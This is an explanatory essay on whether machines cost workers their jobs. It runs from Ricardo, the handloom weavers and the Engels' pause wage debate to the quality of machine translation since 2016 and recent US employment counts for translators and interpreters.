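Economists still discuss the weavers partly because David Ricardo changed his mind about machines. In 1817 another economist, John Barton, wrote to him arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the argument at first. Weaving had taken in so many of the spinners displaced by machines in the cotton districts that many economists of the time had concluded displaced workers soon found other work. They paid less attention to the spinners elsewhere who found none.

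Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and joined the committee on the Poor Laws, where he heard evidence that many labourers could not live on their wages. That August, cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd of about 60,000 people demanding political reform. Up to 18 people died in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Anger among handloom weavers had contributed to the protest.

Ricardo explained, in a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821, how a machine could make its owner richer and workers poorer. He distinguished a country's total output, which covers wages, profits and rent, from its net revenue, which is only the profits and rent. A manufacturer cares about net revenue. If a machine raises net revenue but lowers total output, the manufacturer gains and there is less to pay workers with. Ricardo wrote in a letter that year that if machines could do all the work, there would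 be no demand for labour.

The claim that the weavers persuaded Ricardo is only an inference. Acemoglu and Johnson think it likely, but acknowledge that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Mokyr and his co-authors read the chapter as more hopeful in the long run, since Ricardo expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually the demand for labour. If Ricardo did have the weavers in mind, he was relying on a case in which machines had so far done only part of the damage. But his argument that a machine can reduce the demand for labour does not depend on the weavers, and it does not establish how often this happens.

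### Cotton workers in America

The power loom reached American textile factories in 1814, and employment there grew for decades. By Bessen's figures, making a yard of cotton cloth took about 97% less labour at the end of the nineteenth century than at the start. But Americans' use of cloth grew faster than output per worker, so the industry needed roughly three times as many workers, if they kept the same hours and imports met the same share of demand.

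Bessen counts everyone who worked in the industry, most of them in mills, while the British story is about handloom weavers. His account is therefore a less reassuring counterpart to that story than it is often taken to be, because an industry can add jobs while every handloom weaver in it is ruined. Something close to that happened in Britain. In 1820 Britain had 240,000 handloom weavers in cotton and 126,000 factory workers, a third more people in total than in 1806, but their average pay had fallen by almost half.

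Demand for British cotton was also growing very quickly, much of it from abroad. Imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million lb in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s. Without that growth, 100,000 power looms probably could not have been running in 1833 while at least 200,000 people still wove by hand. The demand kept hand weavers in work but did not keep up their pay, because employers could always find another weaver or, later, buy another power loom.

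The American jobs eventually disappeared as well, in their case because demand for cloth stopped growing. Between 1810 and 2011, output per hour in US cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold, and the price of cloth, after inflation, fell to about a thousandth of what it had been. Demand was nearly saturated by the late twentieth century, and imports took many of the remaining jobs after 1995. The British handloom weavers had lost out within a generation, while demand for cloth was still growing rapidly.

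## Did British workers as a whole lose from the Industrial Revolution?

Most British workers were neither spinners nor weavers. Average real wages rose during the Industrial Revolution, but so slowly before about 1840 that economic historians still argue about who got the gains. Newer estimates suggest that employers did not take a growing share at their workers' expense. Wages seem to have risen slowly mainly because output per worker also rose slowly, while the population grew fast. But these estimates are averages and leave out much of what happened to women.

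### Engels' pause

In an 1845 account of English working-class life, Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Robert Allen named the period when wages lagged behind output after him, in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). According to the estimates that most historians then accepted, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

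The main part of the pause was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year but real wages did not grow. Profits rose from about a fifth of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than two-fifths by the middle of the nineteenth.

Allen's explanation is that capital was scarce. New technology made workers more productive, but only if somebody paid for the machines, the mills and the houses in the growing towns. Firms could not easily replace capital with labour. He puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2 in 1810, so if wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would increase their capital per worker by only about 2%. When technical progress sped up after 1800, demand for capital rose and its owners earned more from it.

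Household budgets from the time show that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new capital had to come from profits and rents. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landlords about 14%. Investment therefore could not rise much unless more income went to property owners. It rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. By the mid-nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the technology, and wages began to keep up with output.

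Allen built a mathematical model of this process and changed one thing at a time. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the model produced no economic growth and no rise in inequality. When he removed population growth, wages almost kept up with output, because Britain no longer had to equip and house so many extra workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so he does not think population growth alone explains the pause.

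The model gets the timing of the pause right, although Allen supplied the division of income only for 1770 and 1860. This supports his mechanism if his figures for wages and output are correct, but most of his critics dispute those figures.

### How much did wages rise?

The 12% rise in real wages comes from a series that the economic historian Charles Feinstein published in 1998. Other estimates for the same sixty years are much higher. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, lists 46.5% from Gregory Clark and 35% from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. If Clark is right, wages kept up with output, as Allen measures it.

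Feinstein and Clark largely agree about how much money workers earned but disagree about what it would buy, above all about bread, as Acemoglu and Johnson's detailed comparison explains. Clark at first assumed that working families spent 18.5% of their budget on bread, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734. Feinstein put the share for bread and flour at about 30%, and Clark later moved closer to that figure. Clark also calculates the price of bread from the price of wheat, because he suspects that the quality of loaves got worse. Allen uses the actual prices of a standard loaf of legally defined quality.

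Acemoglu and Johnson agree with Allen, and they seem to be right, since Clark offers no direct evidence that bread got worse. Allen's price index combines the parts of each series that he trusts most, and its results are much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's. All three find that real wages hardly rose before 1815. Between 1815 and 1851, Clark finds a rise of 51%, Allen 25% and Feinstein 21%.

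Most earlier estimates of annual income start from day wages, although nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) instead used payments to workers hired by the year, and concluded that the earlier estimates were too low for the Industrial Revolution. Part of the difference may be pay for a longer working year. A labourer who earned 20% more by working 20% more days had more money to spend, but his daily pay was the same.

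### Bread prices and cloth prices

The result also depends on whether we measure wages against the prices of what workers buy or of what they produce. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which her employer sells for 20 pence a yard. She earns 100 of the 200 pence and spends it all on bread at 5 pence a loaf. A better machine then raises her output to 15 yards a week, and competition cuts the price of cloth to 13⅓ pence a yard. Her weekly output still sells for 200 pence, and she still earns 100.

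Her wage still buys 20 loaves. Measured by consumer prices, her real wage has not risen, although she produces 50% more. But it has risen by 50% when measured by output prices, in line with what she produces, because her wage used to equal the price of 5 yards of cloth and now equals the price of 7.5. Her employer still gets half of the money, so the whole gain has gone to people who buy cloth.

Something similar happened in Britain. Cotton cloth was getting cheaper, and much of it went abroad. Workers spent nearly three-quarters of their money on food and only about 8% on clothing, by the weights in Allen's price index. To measure wages by output prices, economists use the GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything a country produces. Historians had no annual estimates of it for this period until 2015, so Allen could not use them in 2009. Crafts did, with the same money wages that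 Allen had used:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages, consumer prices | Real wages, output prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1830 | +9.6% | +4.6% | +19.3% |
| 1780–1840 | +38.4% | +20.8% | +44.1% |

Consumer prices are the right choice for judging how well workers lived. On that measure there was still a pause, though a milder one than Allen's headline figures suggest. Output prices are the right choice for judging whether employers kept a larger share. If w is the money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of output and Y the quantity of output, then

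labour's share of national income = wL / pY = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

Labour's share is the wage adjusted for output prices, divided by output per worker. Crafts starts from a share of 55.8% in 1800. By 1830 the wage adjusted for output prices had risen by 19.3% and output per worker by 9.6%, so labour's share was 55.8 × 1.193 ÷ 1.096, or about 60.7%. Using consumer prices instead would give about 53% and make it look as if workers had lost ground to property owners.

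### Did employers take a larger share?

The three main sets of estimates give very different pictures of labour's share of national income:

| Year | Allen (2009) | Crafts | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Allen and Crafts agree about 1800 only because Crafts took his starting figure from Allen's data. The later evidence favours Crafts. In 2019 Allen himself published new estimates, based on tables of the country's social classes compiled during the Industrial Revolution. They put labour's share of national income at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

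In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while rents from land fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. He describes this as a shift from the old rich to the new rich. If he is right, Allen's model explains a fall in labour's share that probably did not happen, although capital may still have been scarce.

Crafts concludes that the Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that quickly raises output at the expense of labour's share. Labour's share did not fall for long, and output per worker grew slowly, by slightly less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. Steam power spread slowly, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers.

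This makes Engels' pause a weaker warning that the owners of AI will take most of the gains. But it is not reassuring either, because a period of slow growth cannot show what happens to wages when technology raises output quickly.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that supports technological development, takes a harder line. Its December 2025 article, *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, accuses anti-corporate activists of using the pause to slow or stop AI. ITIF wants the state to support technology companies, and the article argues for that policy as much as it recounts history.

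The ITIF article's best evidence is the slow growth of productivity, which comes from Crafts, as ITIF (2020) acknowledged in an earlier note. The article also quotes an unnamed study that found large gains for workers after 1820. This appears to be a 1983 article by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, which estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Feinstein's lower estimate has since replaced theirs in most accounts. ITIF adds that anything Engels wrote deserves deep scepticism, but this is irrelevant to the dispute because Allen's wage and output figures do not come from Engels.

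### Dear food and a growing population

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) uses Crafts's work to argue that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented. In its account, wages grew slowly during Engels' pause but no more slowly than in the half-century before, and employers on average paid workers reasonably fairly. It says the main problem was the cost of living, and it blames politicians instead of machines because war and high tariffs on imported grain made food expensive.

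Expensive food hurt workers, but it only partly explains why wages look so much better when measured in output prices than in consumer prices. Crafts also points to the rapid fall in the price of exports such as cotton textiles, caused largely by mechanisation. In 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought 44% fewer imports than in 1801. Many of the people who benefited from cheap British cloth therefore lived abroad. Allen doubts that the grain tariffs mattered much, since his model reproduces the course of wages without them.

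Population growth was probably more important. It rose from about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820, as people married younger and fewer died of smallpox and typhus. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimate how fast the population could grow without pushing real wages down. The limit was 0.4% a year before 1760 and, with better technology, 1.5% afterwards. In their simulation without the surge in births and the fall in deaths, real wages grow by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840 and almost double, compared with actual growth of 0.15% a year in their data.

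Whether workers lost depends on what would have happened without the new technology. If Britain's population had still grown as much, real wages would probably have fallen. The historian Tony Wrigley called even modest wage growth with such population growth a "truly remarkable achievement". Nobody knows how far wages would have fallen. Crafts and Mills calculate a drop of 88% by 1840 if the old limit had still applied, but admit that this is unrealistic. Hans-Joachim Voth, another economic historian, guessed that income per head might have fallen by 8% to 18%.

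Their result also assumes that the population surge had causes outside the economy. If industrial jobs helped young couples marry earlier, industrialisation was partly responsible for the extra competition for work.

Two wage series suggest that growth slowed, which casts doubt on The Economist's claim that wages grew no more slowly than before. In the series that Crafts and Mills use, trend growth was 0.45% a year from 1660 to 1850, three times the rate between 1780 and 1840. In Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.39% a year from 1760 to 1800 and then stopped growing for thirty years.

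### More jobs, and the women missing from the records

The Economist reports that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and that unemployment generally remained modest. Acemoglu and Johnson, who are much more pessimistic about the period, agree that there was no mass unemployment. But the increase was about 1% a year, close to the rate of population growth, so it shows that the economy employed many more people but not that machines created 7.5 million jobs.

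The Economist also says that the mix of jobs changed little until the 1850s, and after that only about as fast as it does today. This is hard to reconcile with the disappearance of hand spinning. By Schneider's estimate, the number of hand spinners equalled nearly a sixth of everyone in work in 1760, and the occupation was gone by the 1830s.

One explanation is that the records describe men's work much better than women's. Parish registers, for example, often gave the father's trade but not the mother's. If a labourer's wife lost her spinning work, the register still listed her husband as a labourer and didn't show the loss.

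Another explanation is that the loss took decades. Losing a sixth of all jobs over sixty years is fewer than three in every hundred per decade, which might not stand out in a chart of the whole economy even with perfect records. The Economist may therefore be right that the recorded mix of jobs changed slowly, but that does not mean few people lost their work.

Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers devastating. Besides the handloom weavers, he mentions farm labourers who had threshed grain by hand in winter. Threshing machines took away the earnings from this work, and labourers rioted between 1830 and 1832.

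Wage series also miss lost work, because they measure only the pay of people who have jobs. A woman who lost her spinning work and found nothing else dropped out of the average, so her lost income didn't lower it. Many poor families had relied on spinning for a third of their income, and their remaining wages would have needed to rise by 50% to make up the loss. Even Clark's estimate of wage growth between 1780 and 1840 is slightly below 50%.

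### New tasks and political power

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. In their view, British workers began to share in the gains only once new technology gave them new tasks and they had enough power to demand a share.

New tasks became important with the railways in the 1830s and widespread after about 1850. Industry began to hire more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work, which made labour more valuable. Workers also slowly gained power. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Later in the century more men got the vote and trade unions could negotiate over pay and conditions. Acemoglu and Johnson also stress that owners could choose which machines to develop and how to run their factories, and that the technology did not require long hours and harsh discipline.

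Other accounts explain the rise in wages without relying on new tasks or political power. In Allen's model, wages rise once there is enough capital. Crafts and Mills attribute the earlier stagnation mainly to population growth. If Crafts is right that labour's share of income did not fall, there is also less need to invoke workers' lack of bargaining power, although with more power they might have won a larger share.

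The timing of wage growth is a problem for the political part of Acemoglu and Johnson's argument. By Crafts's figures, wages adjusted for consumer prices rose by 30% between 1830 and 1850. But most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and trade unions were not legally secure until the 1870s. The Economist adds that the Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, gained ground only after wages had started to grow.

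Bargaining power may have mattered more later. Between 1860 and 1900, real wages grew by 1.61% a year, while output per worker grew by only 1.03%. Stronger unions could be one reason wages grew faster. Cheap grain from America could be another, though Allen does not think it was decisive.

The argument about new tasks has better support. Lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, and Crafts takes this as a sign that new tasks were multiplying. If so, they appeared somewhat earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. But this group is only a rough guide to new tasks, because it included people in old occupations such as shopkeeping.

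Politics made a clearer difference to working conditions than to pay. Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in the mills to ten hours a day. More capital and cheaper food might have raised wages without shortening the working day.

### What wage data miss

The journalist Sarah O'Connor thinks wage data from the Industrial Revolution are the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. In the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026), she points out that the data are patchy and that Britain at the time had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. She sees little reason to expect wages to behave today as they did then.

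Her main objection is that wages do not show how work changed. She cites E. P. Thompson, who observed that some of the most bitter conflicts of the period were about things that cost-of-living figures leave out, such as health, working hours, child labour and independence. She also recommends novels of the time, including Charlotte Brontë's *Shirley* and Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*. Novels can suggest what the changes felt like, but Brontë and Gaskell were not mill workers, and fiction is a poor guide to how common an experience was.

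Average wages don't account for workers' health. Death rates in the growing textile towns rose from the 1820s. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and Acemoglu and Johnson cite a report that in parts of the city 33 privies served 7,095 people. A family that moved to Manchester for better pay raised the average wage, even if the move shortened their lives.

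## How good was machine translation in 2016?

Google's 2016 system translated single sentences much better than the one it replaced, and almost as well as bilingual people. In 2018 a Microsoft research system matched human translators on a test of Chinese news sentences, but professional translators still preferred the human version when they read whole articles. By 2025 machine translations beat professional ones in nine of the 15 language pairs in the field's main annual contest. These tests measured the quality of a translated text, and producing that text is only part of a translator's job.

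### From phrases to whole sentences

Before 2016, Google Translate pieced together translations using a huge table of phrases. Software had built the table by comparing millions of sentences with their human translations and counting which phrases tended to appear together. To translate a new sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked up likely translations of each, and tried different combinations and word orders. It kept the combination with the best score, which depended on how common each phrase pair was and how closely the result resembled ordinary writing in the target language.

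This method did badly when words that belonged together were far apart. In the German sentence "Ich rufe dich morgen an", "rufe" and "an" are two halves of one verb meaning "to phone". A program that translates the halves separately might produce "I shout you tomorrow on" instead of "I'll phone you tomorrow".

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network that reads the whole sentence before it writes anything. One part turns each piece of the source sentence into a list of numbers, and another writes the translation one piece at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the parts of the source that matter most for the next piece, so the final "an" can influence the choice of "phone".

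If X is the source sentence and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the pieces of the translation, the network estimates

P(translation | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

Each term is the probability of the next piece, given the source sentence and the translation so far. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the words that human translators chose. The program then searches for a translation with a high overall probability.

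Earlier neural systems were slow, translated rare words badly and sometimes skipped part of a sentence. Google's engineers broke rare words into smaller pieces ("feud" became "fe" and "ud") and made the program score incomplete translations lower. But the system still translated each sentence without using the previous one as context.

### Google's test

Wu and colleagues took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each of six language directions. People fluent in both languages saw three translations of each sentence side by side, from the old system, the neural system and a bilingual person. They scored each translation from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but might have some grammar mistakes.

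| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% |

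The last column is the neural system's improvement divided by the old system's distance from the human score. For English to Spanish, the old system was 0.619 points below the human score, and the neural system improved on it by 0.543 points. Wu and colleagues call this a reduction in translation errors, but the raters gave overall scores and did not count errors.

This was a big advance for one change of method, though the phrase-based system was already not far behind on the European languages. The test was also easy. Wu and colleagues describe the sentences as relatively simple and isolated, and admit that the raters did not always fully understand them without context. They left longer texts and difficult cases for later work. They concluded that the system approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators on some of the test sets, which is a weaker claim than in many later retellings.

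### Microsoft's claim of human parity

Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) went further and claimed human parity. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine translations and for human translations of the same test sentences.

The sentences came from WMT, an annual contest for translation systems. Microsoft hired bilingual crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. Each worker saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch workers who were not paying attention.

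| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| New human translation, commissioned by Microsoft | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Best system in the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| Contest's original human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public translation service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

The half-point difference between the top two scores was not significant, so by the paper's definition the machine had reached parity. But the winning system was a research project that combined nine models. The services that anyone could use in October 2017 scored 12 to 14 points below the human translation, so even on this test, the systems available to translators' customers did not yet match human translation.

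The result also depended on which human translation the research system was compared with. The system beat the contest's original translation by almost seven points, but Hassan and colleagues acknowledged that this translation contained errors.

The test may also have been too small to detect a real difference. Hassan and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other samples of sentences. The new human translation scored higher than the best Microsoft research system on all three, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

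Hassan and colleagues did not expect their result to hold automatically for other languages or kinds of text, and they stressed that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors. When they checked 500 of the machine's sentences, they found wrong words in nearly 8% and missing words in about 5%.

### Whole articles and professional judges

Within months, two groups of researchers had retested Microsoft's translations. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) hired professional translators with nearly 14 years' experience on average. The translators saw the human and machine translations side by side and judged which was better, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for an entire article.

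The professional translators who compared the translations with the Chinese chose the machine translation of single sentences 103 times and the human one 86 times, a difference that could easily be chance. For whole articles, they chose the human translation 104 times and the machine one 74 times, a statistically significant difference. Other translators judged only the quality of the English. They preferred the human translation even for single sentences, by 106 to 66, and more strongly for articles.

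An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a German rental contract contains these two sentences, and a machine translates them separately:

- "Der Mieter zahlt eine Kaution von 900 Euro." becomes "The tenant pays a deposit of 900 euros."
- "Der Vermieter gibt die Kaution beim Auszug zurück." becomes "The landlord returns the bond when the tenant moves out."

Both translations are correct, since "deposit" and "bond" are both possible words for *Kaution*. A judge who sees them one at a time has no reason to mark either down. But a tenant who reads them together may think there are two payments and only one is refunded.

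Läubli and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the Microsoft data. In a six-sentence article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine gave it three different names, one of which began with "Twitter". The machine translated each sentence in isolation, so it could hardly have kept the name consistent except by luck.

The experiment had only four judges for accuracy and four for the English, and they often disagreed. But the comparison between sentences and articles is fair, because the translations came from the same two sources and the judges were professionals in both cases.

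Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English. The contest's organisers had paid for these translations, and Microsoft's system then translated them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the translations, with the neighbouring sentences in view. The human translation ranked significantly higher than Microsoft's for sentences originally written in Chinese. Microsoft's ranked slightly higher for sentences originally written in English, but the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's published scores and found that the human translation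 was significantly better once they excluded the sentences originally written in English.

The judges' expertise also mattered. On the original Chinese sentences, professionals saw a clear gap between human and machine translation, while non-professionals saw a smaller gap that was not statistically significant. This is modest evidence, since it comes from five judges and one language direction, but it fits other research cited by Toral and colleagues, in which crowd workers were more forgiving of machine translation than professionals.

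They also had doubts about the human translation, which contained phrases such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture". They suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had carelessly corrected a machine's output. The machine had therefore tied with a rather weak human translator on partly simplified text, according to lenient judges who could not see the context.

### What the tests left out

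Microsoft's raters judged finished translations of news sentences. Nobody had to find out what a client wanted, and mistakes in the translations had no consequences.

A lot of paid translation is different. A company planning a merger may not be willing to paste the contract into a free website. A translated advertising slogan can convey the original meaning accurately and still fail to sell anything, so the question Microsoft asked its raters would be the wrong one. A client may ask for a translation of a manual without mentioning that it has to use the same terms as last year's edition. A good translator would ask about this, but the systems of 2016 and 2018 could only translate the text they were given, one sentence at a time.

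Somebody also has to take responsibility for mistakes. If 5.5% of sentences have missing words, and the errors fall at random, about 36% of eight-sentence articles will have at least one such sentence. That may be fine for a reader who wants the gist of the news, but not for a patient information leaflet, and a customer who cannot read the target language cannot tell which leaflets are affected. In some settings the law also requires a human translator.

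Machines could not do a translator's whole job in 2016 or 2018, though people who use translators as a reassuring example often assume they could. Translators did keep working, but the years after 2016 show what happens when a machine does one central task cheaply and fairly well, not what happens when it can do the whole job.

However, a machine can take work from professionals without matching their quality. If a hotel wants to know what foreign guests wrote in their reviews, a free translation with a few mistakes may be good enough that the hotel will not pay for a better one. The failed parity claims therefore do not prove that translators' work was safe.

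### The quality of machine translation since 2024

The quality gap has since closed for many languages. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) re-examined the detailed error ratings from WMT's contests, in which raters scored a human translation alongside the machine translations. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three pairs in 2024.

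The language pairs changed from year to year, so the best comparison is English to German, which appears in all three years. A human translation ranked first in both 2022 and 2023. In 2024, the two human translations ranked sixth and ninth out of 19. The texts also changed each year, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

The top translation systems were increasingly large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The contest's organisers declared in the subtitle of their report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), that the era of these models had arrived but that machine translation was still an unsolved problem.

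The 2025 contest addressed several of the objections to Microsoft's test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest used texts originally written in the source language, kept paragraphs and documents together, and selected harder material when there was enough to choose from. Professional raters marked the errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of 16 language pairs. It matched or beat the professional human translation in 10 of the 15 pairs that had one.

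| Direction | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

These scores are out of 100 and can be compared only within a row, because each language had different raters. Some languages had very few raters, and a single person rated all the Czech and German translations in the table, so those two results partly reflect one person's taste.

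For some languages, machine translation was still useless. Machine translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, scored below 10 out of 100 and were often in Swahili instead. The human translation also scored below 10, so something was probably wrong with it or with the ratings too.

The human translations in these contests are not the best that people can do. Kim and colleagues report that raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human segments, depending on the language pair. Kocmi and colleagues point out that professionals produced the 2025 translations but did not necessarily revise them as thoroughly as they would a sworn translation or a published novel. Machines now beat ordinary commissioned work in many languages, but the contest did not test whether they also beat a specialist whose work a second translator has checked.

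Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, but this may not mean that creative translation is now easy for machines. The English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. They also note that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice.

Automatic scoring cannot yet replace a person who knows both languages. Software ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first for translating English into Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and scoring software usually does not check for that. Kim and colleagues found a related weakness when they put wrong names into the human translations that scoring software uses for comparison. None of the eight scoring programs they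 tested dealt with this reliably, although a wrong name can be the most serious mistake in a contract or a medical record.

The contest has also moved closer to what clients ask for. Its plans for 2026 add instructions to each text, such as a list of required terms, a formal tone or a file format to preserve, and systems lose marks for ignoring them (WMT, 2026). This covers part of the work that the 2018 test left out, although the client's wishes are still given in writing, so nobody has to ask for them.

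Direct comparisons between machines and unaided human translators are becoming rarer because machines now translate well. WMT encouraged the translators who prepared its 2026 human versions to start from machine output, and it planned to have no human version for many languages. In the rules for a companion contest on automatic scoring, WMT (2026) describes all of the reference translations as machine output that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. Comparing a machine's translation with one of these references therefore partly means comparing it with another machine's work.

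## Did machine translation reduce the number of translators?

Machine translation probably reduced the number of translators in the United States. For more than a decade, though, the occupation kept growing, but more slowly than it would have otherwise. The official count has been falling only since 2023. Freelancers seem to have lost work faster than employees, and some of the best-known statistics exclude freelancers.

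### How the verdict changed

In 2023 and 2024, most people who wrote about translators treated them as a reason not to worry about AI's effect on jobs. Understanding AI reported that the number of US translators and interpreters rose 19% between 2010 and 2021. In June 2024, Michigan Public cited growth of 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, and Census Bureau figures showing a further rise of 11% between 2020 and 2023.

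Daron Acemoglu told Michigan Public that AI was not reliable enough to take over even translation, which he considered one of the best test cases. Luis von Ahn, head of the language-learning company Duolingo, thought that translators working with machines had made translation cheaper and that customers had therefore bought more of it. Acemoglu's explanation is already out of date, given how well machines did in the 2025 translation contest. Von Ahn's explanation relies on elastic demand, and it works only while each translation still takes some human time.

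Two years later the same occupation looked like a warning. In June 2026 the Financial Times, in *How AI has de-skilled translation*, reported that translators and interpreters' share of all US employment was almost 20% below its peak. (The number of jobs will have fallen by less than that if total employment grew. With 5% growth in total employment, for example, a 20% fall in the share means 16% fewer jobs.)

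The newest official count is 73,900 jobs in 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) page *Interpreters and Translators*. The table compares it with earlier BLS counts and forecasts reported by Understanding AI, the trade news site Slator, the OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) and O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*.

| Year | Jobs for translators and interpreters | Growth that BLS expected over the next ten years |
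|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58,400 | – |
| 2016 | 68,200 | 18% |
| 2021 | 69,400 | about 20% |
| 2023 | 78,300 | – |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 2% |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 2% |

The number of translators fell by 5.6% between 2023 and 2025, and forecasts for the occupation fell even more sharply. In 2016, BLS expected the occupation to add 12,100 jobs by 2026, for a total of 80,300, but by 2025 it had added only 5,700.

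BLS still expects 1,500 more jobs by 2035, partly because more deaf people are using sign-language interpreters on video calls. It also argues that computers cannot yet match human translators in most cases. That is out of date for written text in many languages, so this forecast may be too high as well.

The decline so far is small enough that it could have happened without dismissals. The number of jobs fell by 1.9% between 2024 and 2025. BLS expects about 6,000 openings a year, or 8% of the occupation, mostly to replace people who retire or move to other work.

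### What the official counts hide

BLS counts translators, who work with text, together with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. Suppose there are 35,000 of each. If a fifth of the translators lose their jobs while the number of interpreters grows by a fifth, the total is still 70,000, even though there are 7,000 fewer translators.

Employee counts by industry may reflect a shift of this kind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 20,490 translators and interpreters in professional and technical services, the category that includes translation agencies, in May 2021. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 18,150. Over the same period, the number in schools rose from 9,710 to 10,270. But the number in hospitals, which presumably employ mainly interpreters, fell from 4,990 to 4,520, so the pattern is not consistent.

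The May 2023 survey of employers also leaves out the self-employed, who held 32% of translator and interpreter jobs in the wider BLS count for 2023, according to Slator. This is the main reason the survey's total was 51,560, compared with 78,300 in the wider count.

By 2025 the self-employed share had fallen to 28%. That works out to about 25,100 self-employed translators and interpreters in 2023 and 20,700 in 2025, a fall of 17%, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. On these figures, the whole decline since 2023 was among the self-employed. Because the shares are rounded, the fall could be several hundred larger or smaller, but rounding is not enough to explain it.

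This is hard to reconcile with the Financial Times's data, which cover only employees and show a marked fall over five years. The two sources differ on who lost the work, and an occupation this small is difficult to measure, but both indicate that the long period of growth is over.

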